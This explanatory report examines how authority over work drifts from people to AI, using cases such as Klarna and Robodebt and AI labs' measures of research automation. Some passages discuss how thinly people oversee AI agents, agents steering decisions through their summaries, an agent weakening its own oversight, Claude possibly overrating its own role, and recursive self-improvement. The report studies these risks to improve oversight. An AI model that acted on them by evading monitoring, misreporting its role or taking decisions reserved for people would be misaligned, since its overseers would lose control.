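Under most of these criteria, people keep the judgment-heavy work. The last criterion conflicts with the first, though, because someone who doesn't know a tool well enough to use it will also struggle to judge whether Claude has used it properly. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem. Delegation may therefore have spread most easily to work that staff were least able to check.

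Many interviewees started with simple requests and moved on to harder ones as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes they mostly knew, and finally for the daily commute, where they now take whatever route it suggests. A driver in an unfamiliar city gives up very little by following the app because they have no route of their own in mind. On the commute, the driver knows a way home but no longer compares it with the app's suggestion. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority has passed to the app, but a record of how often the driver used it would not show this change.

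Staff said they kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. But many called this boundary a "moving target" that they renegotiated as models improved, which is consistent with the tenfold rise in design and planning. Engineers could still have kept the design decisions for themselves if they asked Claude for possible designs and then chose one. The transcripts show that they discussed design with Claude, but not who made the final decision.

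Some interviewees worried that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A few engineers did some work without AI to stay in practice. If these skills fade, the AI's real authority will grow even if people want to check its work as carefully as before.

Later figures point to further widening. Anthropic's staff intervened less often per session by the end of 2025, and Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 the company's agents ran for far more hours than its employees worked. Anthropic has since begun to assign automation levels to categories of its AI research. At OpenAI, Codex spread from engineers to legal and recruiting staff within months. None of these figures shows how much work people hand over without checking it, which the survey question was meant to measure.

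### An office assistant in 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms. Workers chosen at random received an AI tool built into the software they already used for email, documents and meetings, and the others did not. This design can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, which a comparison of February with August can't do. The experiment also took place at ordinary firms rather than AI companies, which are unusual workplaces.

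About 80% of those who got the tool used it. In the second half of the experiment, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. If the tool had no effect on people who didn't use it, the average saving for everyone with access was 1.6 hours a week (0.8 × 2). However, Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the number or mix of tasks workers did.

An earlier version of the paper suggests that this is because workers changed habits they could change alone, but not those that required other people to change too. In the invented claims department, a handler can decide alone to draft letters with AI, but needs the consent of colleagues and a manager to cancel the meeting where the team agrees on large settlements, or to let an AI make the first offer to claimants.

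This is good evidence that giving individuals an AI tool doesn't by itself reorganise their work. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because the experiment took place in the tool's first year and the tool was an assistant for writing, email and meetings. The experiment could also have missed a shift in decision share. For example, a manager who used to weigh up each request but now sends whatever reply the assistant suggests still has the task of answering requests, and only finishes it sooner.

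Differences in the tool, the staff, the date or the method could explain the contrast with Anthropic. Finding out which matters most would require a similar experiment with agents, preferably one that gave them to whole teams.

### Start-ups and the departments they never built

Some firms have relied on AI from the beginning, so they have nothing to reorganise. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) used workforce data, product descriptions and job postings to compare such start-ups with others. The AI-native firms' hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter, but investors valued both groups about equally.

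Kim and Koning distinguish between using AI to change how employees work and building it into what the firm sells. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, only AI in the product explained the differences they found. Meyer retells one of their examples in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*. FazeShift sells a service in which AI agents handle accounts receivable, collecting what customers owe. A conventional supplier would need people to handle unusual cases, but FazeShift's agents handle those too, and the company never set up a department for them.

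Researchers who track how delegation widens would find little to measure at such a start-up, because no person did the work before. They would also miss some of the delegation by its customers. Suppose the invented insurer hires a start-up whose agents settle all its windscreen claims. The insurer's handlers would then make fewer requests to their own AI, so delegation would appear to have declined in its usage telemetry. Evidence that delegation had widened would be in the insurer's purchasing records.

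The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the flatter hierarchies, because founders who want a small company may be drawn to products that AI can deliver. In one sample, AI-native firms were valued 76% higher per employee than other firms, but a valuation reflects investors' hopes as well as what employees and agents produce today.

An experiment gives firmer evidence about why firms find new uses for AI. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for it than the rest, mainly in product development and strategy. Both groups were looking for uses over the same period, so better models can't explain the gap. Delegation can therefore widen after managers hear what other firms are doing, although finding a use is only a first step towards handing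 over the work.

Established companies often keep much simpler records. Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *TVS Sidekick*, describe an assistant that a logistics company built to answer employees' questions from its own documents and code. The company counts messages and users, measures response times and messages per session, and can break down the volume by department, job title and type of question. These records could show that employees are using the assistant for a wider range of tasks. But the number of messages might not change if employees went from asking what a delivery contract says to asking which carrier to hire and following the advice. The company would have to notice the new type of question and find out what people did with the answers.

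### Did Klarna take work back from AI?

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a well-known example of a firm that reversed course. Its OpenAI-powered customer service assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The company also laid off workers and paused hiring, according to Customer Experience Dive.

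In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. Its managers had thus openly approved the wider role for AI and later limited it just as openly.

It is less clear that Klarna moved much work from AI back to people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new recruits would log in remotely when needed, and that Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outsourcing firms. If so, many of the recruits would take over work from other people. Klarna also told Fortune that, apart from hiring these freelancers, it still didn't replace employees who left. By early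 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra.

Even that figure can't show whether people took work back, because the amount of work an AI does can grow while its share shrinks. If 2.3 million conversations were two-thirds of the total, customers started about 3.45 million chats that month. Suppose the total later doubled to 6.9 million and the AI handled half of them. Its workload would have risen by 50%, even though people's share of the chats had risen from a third to half. To show whether people took work back, Klarna would have to publish the AI's share of chats before and after May 2025, ideally with the share of customers who asked for a person and got one.

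Promising customers that they can reach a person is a real change in either case, because it lets them decide whether the AI handles their problem. This limits the AI's authority even if few customers ask for a person.

### Robodebt: how the human checks disappeared

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that reclaimed supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It involved no generative AI, only data matching and fixed rules. But few cases of automation have left such detailed public evidence of who approved what, because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained hundreds of thousands of internal documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, and an earlier investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), sets out how the procedure changed. (The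 Ombudsman handles complaints about government agencies, and Centrelink is the programme that pays benefits.)

The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. This produced around 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The department then removed these checks in stages.

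| Stage | What staff did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Investigated about 20,000 cases a year and established what people had earned in each fortnight | |
| 2015 pilots and interim process | Processed cases by hand, 100,000 of them in the interim process, and spoke to everyone who responded | Tax data could now support a debt if the person didn't respond |
| July 2016, limited release | Helped with a first 1,000 cases | People had to explain discrepancies online |
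| September 2016, full release | Dealt mainly with enquiries and exceptional cases | Software sent 20,000 letters a week, calculated debts and could add a 10% penalty |

The most important change, which allowed a review to end in a debt without confirmation from the person or the employer, came before the automation. Officers applied this approach by hand during the interim process, and the software later followed it. In a later paper, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office likewise put the department's approach to finding facts, and the quality of information it was willing to base decisions on, first among the changes.

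Where information was missing, the scheme spread a person's income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year. Take an invented student who earns $1,300 in each of ten fortnights, $13,000 in all, and then lives on benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year:

> assumed income per fortnight = $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500

The student correctly reported no income for those 16 fortnights, but the calculation adds $500 to each, producing $8,000 of "undeclared" income that the student did not earn in that period. Staff had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that the result was accurate.

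In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers that the plan would need a change in the law, because benefits depended on people's actual income in each fortnight. The Minister for Social Services agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet didn't mention averaging, and stated that no new legislation was needed and that the way income was assessed would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March without having the facts.

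The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

An auditor who asked whether anybody had approved the automation would therefore have found a dated Cabinet decision. But Cabinet did not know that averages would replace evidence, so its approval didn't cover the change that mattered. In practice, a calculation now determined whether many people owed money, although the law still required a decision based on their actual earnings.

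**Records that could have shown the change.** The department had several numbers that should have raised the alarm, or could have produced them from its files:

- **Response rate.** Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could expect to calculate most debts without hearing from the person.
- **Debts based on averages.** By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.
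- **Requests to employers.** Officers had regularly used their legal powers to obtain payroll records, and the new procedure dropped this step. A monthly count would have shown the loss of the check directly.
- **Cases per year.** The department expected 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as under the manual process. No plausible increase in staff would have allowed officers to examine each one as before.
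- **Successful appeals.** Tribunal members set aside debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those individual cases and otherwise carried on.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that about 20% of cases ended without a debt, much the same as under the manual process, and accepted that the system was accurate given the information available to it. The rate was misleadingly reassuring because it counted every debt the department raised, correct or not.

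The stable rate should have looked suspicious. Staff had previously picked the 20,000 most suspicious discrepancies, while the new scheme was meant to go through all of them. The full set would have included a larger share of innocent discrepancies, so a larger share of cases should have ended without a debt. One possible reason that share didn't rise is that averaging created debts where a careful officer would have found none.

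The scheme was also harder to follow because its name changed. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four names for it between 2015 and 2019. Anyone who compiled separate statistics under each name would have had no continuous series from the manual process to the last version.

Robodebt's 2015 interim process suggests that a human in the loop would not have been enough, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". People handled the cases in the interim process, but they could still raise a debt from tax data alone when nobody responded. Earlier officers had to find evidence before they decided, a job the later ones largely no longer had.

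Staff did make some difference, because an officer on the phone could listen to a person's explanation and guide them through the process. The department made such calls less likely by deliberately leaving the compliance team's number off the first letters. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission as calling the software "extremely rigid", since its rules stayed in force until somebody changed them.

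In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

### Triggers, approvals and rules

These organisations differ greatly in what set off the change and in how visible the decision was.

| Case | What set off the change | Who approved it | Which rule changed |
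|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers | Better models and growing trust | Individual engineers, task by task | None that interviewees described |
| Office assistant in 66 firms | Researchers gave random workers access | The firms that took part | None needed, and the mix of tasks stayed the same |
| AI-native start-ups | A product built around AI | Founders | No earlier rule existed |
| Klarna, expansion of AI | Lower cost | Top management | Hiring stopped |
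| Klarna, return of human service | Lower quality | Top management | Customers could always reach a person |
| Robodebt | Expected savings of $1.7 billion from the wider budget package | Ministers and a Cabinet committee, which was not told about averaging | The department's procedure, but not the law |

A register of approved AI uses would have worked quite well at Klarna, where managers made the decisions and announced them. It would have missed most of the widening among Anthropic's engineers, because each of them delegated a little more at a time and no single step needed approval. For Robodebt, the register would have contained an incorrect entry. To know what it has delegated, an organisation therefore also has to look at how the work is done, including what evidence a decision rests on and who collected it.

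The cases can't show how common each pattern is. Anthropic studied itself because it develops AI, journalists followed Klarna because its chief executive made bold claims, and Robodebt led to a royal commission because it harmed so many people. A department where delegation widened gradually without a scandal would be unlikely to appear in sources like these.

These cases do suggest that the people affected by a decision need a way to push back. Klarna changed course when it judged that service had suffered, and its dissatisfied customers can use another payment company. Welfare recipients could not switch to another provider. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017, but the debt scheme continued for almost three more years.

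The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek review, publication of the rules behind those decisions, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), newer Australian systems go further than Robodebt because a reviewer hearing an appeal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If this is right, formal authority has moved to the system along with real authority, so the change is no longer drift. Staff would also never be recorded as overruling the system, however often they thought it was wrong.

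## How AI companies measure delegation of their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their own research they delegate to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Both companies argue that the public should be able to follow how close they are to that point.

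AI companies can measure delegation in more detail than most other organisations could, because they build the AI, keep its logs and employ the people who use it. Fortune (2026) called the picture in OpenAI's September post "unusually granular".

AI companies are also a poor guide to other workplaces. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, far more than an insurer would plausibly spend on each claims handler. Wilmers and colleagues chose to study Anthropic because it has organised its work around AI, with agents that join conversations on Slack, its messaging system. Much of the work at AI companies is also programming, which is comparatively easy to check.

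The companies also have an interest in how the numbers look, though it isn't clear whether high or low figures would serve them better. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. High figures might impress investors, but they might also make regulation more likely.

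### Automation levels AL0 to AL5

O*NET is too coarse for measuring AI research. Its closest match to an AI researcher has only 15 tasks, starting with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore proposes a separate list of over 60 tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

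Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic uses the same scale and calls the ratings automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The last column of the table illustrates the levels with an invented example, an engineer who looks after a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data).

| Level | What AI does, according to Epoch AI | Invented example |
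|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | The engineer watches the charts and restarts the run when it crashes |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how the work is done or who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while the person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts a program that plots the charts, and the engineer checks it |
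| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while the person makes the calls and puts the pieces together | An agent looks for the cause of a slowdown, and the engineer reads its findings and chooses a repair |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the person supervises, corrects course and approves the results | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy and approves the repairs it prepares |
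| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent repairs the run overnight and nobody looks at what it did |

The scale combines several dimensions of scope into a single grade. From one level to the next, AI usually does larger pieces of the work, makes more decisions by itself, and people check it less. The grade is easy to follow over time, but it doesn't show which of these has changed.

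The boundary between AL4 and AL5 also depends on how carefully the engineer reviews repairs before approving them. If the engineer approves every repair without reading it, the task still meets the description of AL4 but runs much as it would at AL5. Authority could drift in this way without changing the grade.

Epoch AI's own ratings are its researchers' judgments, and they call the exercise "quite subjective". They tried to split a task wherever AI would plausibly take over its parts at different times, and went into more detail where research depends on "taste", such as in deciding whether to scale up a training method. A list of human tasks can also mislead about AI. For example, agents may never need to write a memo summarising their results if they can share them in other ways.

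### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the levels to the company's own work. It also covers how well people and software oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), sets out how the company assigned the levels:

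1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 groups, of which 378 are categories at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so between 64% and 74% must have been at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

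A quarter of the work moving from close direction to supervision within six months would be a major change for any organisation. But calling it a 26-fold increase overstates the change, because that figure counts only work that crosses one threshold. Suppose that in February 90% of the work was at AL3 and 10% at AL2, and that 26% of all work then moved from AL3 to AL4. The average level would have risen from 2.9 to about 3.2.

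A threshold can exaggerate change within a category too. The evaluator assigns each category a single level, even though staff might let Claude lead some of its tasks and direct it closely in others. If the evaluator based that level on the majority of tasks, and the share led by Claude rose from 45% to 55% in a quarter of the categories, the index would jump from zero to 25%.

Claude grades its own contribution, so any tendency to overrate its role would raise the index. Human researchers could test for this by grading the same tasks without seeing Claude's grades. The February figure presumably applies the July task list to earlier work. If so, it omits any tasks that staff had stopped doing by July.

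Two data points are also a weak basis for forecasting. The share led by Claude would reach 100% in early 2028 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but by November 2026 if it kept multiplying at the rate it did between February and August. Even at 100%, people would still supervise and approve the work, by the definition of AL4.

### What OpenAI's agent workdays measure

In its September 2026 post, OpenAI used Epoch AI's six categories, but not its levels, to classify the tokens its researchers' coding agents produced. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, all categories had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

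Agents could have a large influence on plans even though planning accounts for a small share of their tokens. Code takes many tokens, but "stop the second run and give its chips to the first" takes about a dozen words, so an agent could recommend every such decision without making the planning category noticeably larger. Most of the tokens go into carrying out research, as one would expect whether people or agents choose the direction.

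Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from outside the agents' logs. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, those requests haven't moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Researchers have apparently begun to ask agents for advice they used to get from colleagues, a change that could easily fail to show up in a count of finished tasks.

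OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded more often between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. This result covers only tasks whose outcome a classifier could determine, which probably excludes much of the work that depends on judgment. By September the company believed it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description could fit either AL3 or AL4, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI delegates more than Anthropic.

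The best-known of OpenAI's figures is a ratio:

> agent workdays per human workday = total running time of agents ÷ total working time of people

The ratio was below 1 until June 2026. It rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 by November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

The amount of research done in an hour of running time varies, so a ratio of 5.7 doesn't mean that people now do 1 ÷ (1 + 5.7), or about 15%, of the research. If a researcher has eight agents try the same problem and discards seven of the answers, the ratio rises although the research gains only one answer. A faster model also lowers the ratio without any change in what people delegate, just as it shortens turns in Claude Code.

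The ratio is also an average over people whose usage varies widely. The 90th-percentile user in OpenAI's research organisation consumed more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day in August, about 12 times the median, so a few heavy users could account for much of the agents' running time. "Researcher" also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and a comparison with another company would need to use the same definition.

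Counts of code raise similar problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. This conclusion assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, eight times as many lines do only four times as much.

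Neither ratio shows who makes the decisions. While agents do 5.7 days of work, a person could spend the whole workday deciding what the agents investigate and which results to believe, or just clicking "approve".

The ratio limits how closely people can supervise agents. In August, a person watching full-time had 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, which fell to 10 or 11 minutes by November. Reading only the finished output takes less time, but Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical staff at Anthropic would still need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees there have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow.

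### Does "AI leads" mean that AI decides?

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety risks, use "handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate all of their research and development to AI agents. They divide handoff into carrying out work, reviewing it and making decisions. In their summary, they take the rise from under 1% to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing off "important high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions".

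The 26% figure doesn't support this. At AL4, by definition, a person supervises the work and approves the result. The figure covers many kinds of tasks, and Claude could lead all of them without deciding whether a model is safe to release. Later in the same report, Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff. People still set higher-level directions, and senior staff and committees still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

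Their claim that companies are close to handing off the execution of research completely has a similar problem. It rests partly on 90% of work being at AL3 or above, but most of that work is at AL3, where people direct the AI closely and combine the pieces themselves.

Their report does offer better evidence of a shift. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the same dataset and hypothesis, the agents' choices of method could reverse the answer. A person who sets only the question may therefore have less control over the research than "direction" suggests. But the Anthropic project is only one case, and it did not involve approving a costly training run or releasing a model.

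Pistillo and colleagues also point to how little of the agents' activity people review. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People examine about 50 of them:

> share that people review = 50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%, or less

This figure is very low, but it describes a search for harmful behaviour in which software does the first round of sorting. It doesn't count the researchers who read what their own agents have produced, so a person could still be approving every result at AL4. It also doesn't show how carefully those researchers read. A separate system checks actions before agents take them, and according to IT之家 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That rate also measures how often software intervenes rather than how much people know about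 the work.

The strongest argument that companies will delegate decisions next is that a research project can go no faster than its human steps allow. In a hypothetical ten-week project, people's decisions and reviews take two weeks. If agents cut the other eight weeks to one, the project takes three weeks, and people account for two-thirds of it. Making the agents twice as fast again would save half a week, while halving the time people take would save a full week. A company racing its competitors would therefore have a growing incentive to shorten or skip the human steps. That is a good reason to expect companies to delegate decisions, but it isn't evidence that they already have.

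Real authority could also shift to AI agents while people keep the final say. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents already help to generate the tests for new models and to summarise, filter and analyse the results. A committee that decides on a release after reading such a summary has formal authority, but if it has no other source of information, the agents that wrote the summary may largely determine its decision. An index of automation levels can't show whether this is happening, so the concern may be justified even though the 26% figure doesn't establish it.

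Several kinds of evidence would support the stronger claim:

- **Levels for decisions.** Anthropic could report separately how much of the work in Epoch AI's "decide" category is at AL4 or AL5. A large share there would mean much more than the same share in coding.
- **Permissions.** A rule that lets an agent start an expensive training run, release a model or weaken its own oversight would show that formal authority had moved.
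- **Records of particular decisions.** For real authority, these would have to show who gathered the evidence, what the approvers examined for themselves, and whether they ever reached a different conclusion from the agents.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report measures of this general kind to the government.

In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after a security incident involving its agents. People evidently still had the power to stop an important part of the research. But a pause after an alarming discovery shows little about who decides when nothing prompts managers to look more closely than usual.

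### What METR could check

Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves. The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but received free tokens.

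METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
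|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

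A faster pace could have causes other than delegation, so it doesn't measure delegation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

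They think other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's index, in which Claude led hardly any work as late as February, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. The same speed-up could come from Claude leading a quarter of the work or from people closely directing Claude in nearly all of the work. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR measured the trend on well-specified tasks, so extending it doesn't show when AI could take over choosing what to research, much less when a company would allow it.

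Outsiders can verify only part of METR's reasoning. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers catch up. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

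The access nevertheless revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote internally. In a public report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

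METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The estimate is too uncertain and too close to two for a threshold of exactly two to give a clear yes or no.

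An index that draws on 15,000 recorded tasks is a clear improvement on Anthropic's earlier evidence, a staff survey that the company had used to assess the same risks. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in May and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as the automation index. The evaluators could take a random sample of the tasks Claude is supposed to lead and ask the person responsible for each to explain what they approved and why. If many could not do so, the work would belong closer to AL5 than the index suggests.

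## Which indicators could give early warning

If people can't explain what they approved, authority drift has probably already happened. An organisation that wants to choose how much AI decides needs an earlier signal, while it still has that choice. Most usage figures are poor early warnings because researchers designed them to describe how people use AI, and they can rise for harmless reasons.

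### Five tests for a warning indicator

A good warning indicator would pass five tests:

1. It moves before real authority has shifted, or at least while people could still easily take the work back.
2. It separates drift from deliberate delegation, so it reacts differently when managers openly let AI pay small claims than when handlers stop reading its proposals.
3. The organisation can collect it at a reasonable cost and without losing the trust of its staff.
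4. It is hard to game, meaning that nobody can easily improve the number without improving what it stands for.
5. It has a level that triggers action, which somebody has chosen in advance.

Passing all five at once is difficult. Early signals are usually ambiguous. If handlers spend less time on each proposal, they may have stopped checking or become better at it. An unambiguous signal, such as a lawsuit over a settlement nobody can explain, tends to come too late. Precise trigger levels also have a drawback, according to one respondent in a survey of AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite: the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk behind it.

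### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that AI companies could track as they automate their research. Several of them are meant to help track one quantity:

> oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

The need for oversight grows when AI makes more errors, produces more work or takes part in more important decisions. If the AI in the invented claims department doubles its proposals and handlers keep reading the same number with the same care, the gap between needed and actual oversight widens. AI can also narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs, other AI tools can help people check those logs, and a more reliable model needs less checking.

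Chan and colleagues distinguish people's capacity for oversight from the oversight they achieve. An insurer with plenty of experienced claims handlers has the capacity, but it will achieve little oversight if it tells them to clear the backlog by Friday.

The gap has no natural unit, so nobody can calculate it directly. Four of the proposed metrics come closest to showing who decides.

A company could track AI's role in high-stakes decisions by giving the people involved a short survey after each one, such as the decision to launch a training run. The survey would ask whether AI generated the options they chose from, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made recommendations that they adopted with little change. The question about options is valuable because a count of overruled proposals can't show which options the AI left out. The company could attach the survey to its sign-off form.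 But the answers would be subjective, and people might understate the AI's role to protect their reputation.

One indicator is how much of their time researchers spend reviewing AI output, which software would measure by classifying what they do on their screens. The software would not capture how hard they concentrate or any thinking they do away from the computer.

**Defects by level of review.** For a random sample of AI outputs, the company would record whether a person had reviewed each one, what defects it had, and when somebody found them. Simply comparing defect rates in reviewed and unreviewed outputs could mislead, because people tend to review the riskiest work. If claims handlers check every injury claim and no windscreen claims, the reviewed claims could easily contain more errors than the unreviewed ones, even if review prevents many others.

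**Permission lists** set out what an AI system may do alone and what needs a person's approval. A company has to settle most of this anyway before it can give agents access to its systems. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the list, for example if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without looking at them.

Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, so the best time to intervene may have passed before the metrics look worrying. They add that handing AI the last human step in research, such as setting the direction, could greatly change the pace of research but barely affect the metrics.

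Bodkin and colleagues object that the metrics have no threshold for excessive risk. Chan and colleagues come closest to giving one when they say they would be concerned if AI use in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI output rose together, but they don't say by how much.

### Decisions that stay with people

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a simpler trigger. Each AI company would list the consequential decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or shutting down agents. It would then report every case in which an agent made one of these decisions. A single breach would justify an investigation.

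AI companies don't yet seem to have such lists. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choices such as which experiment to run next, but not safety-critical ones such as whether to relax monitoring of agents.

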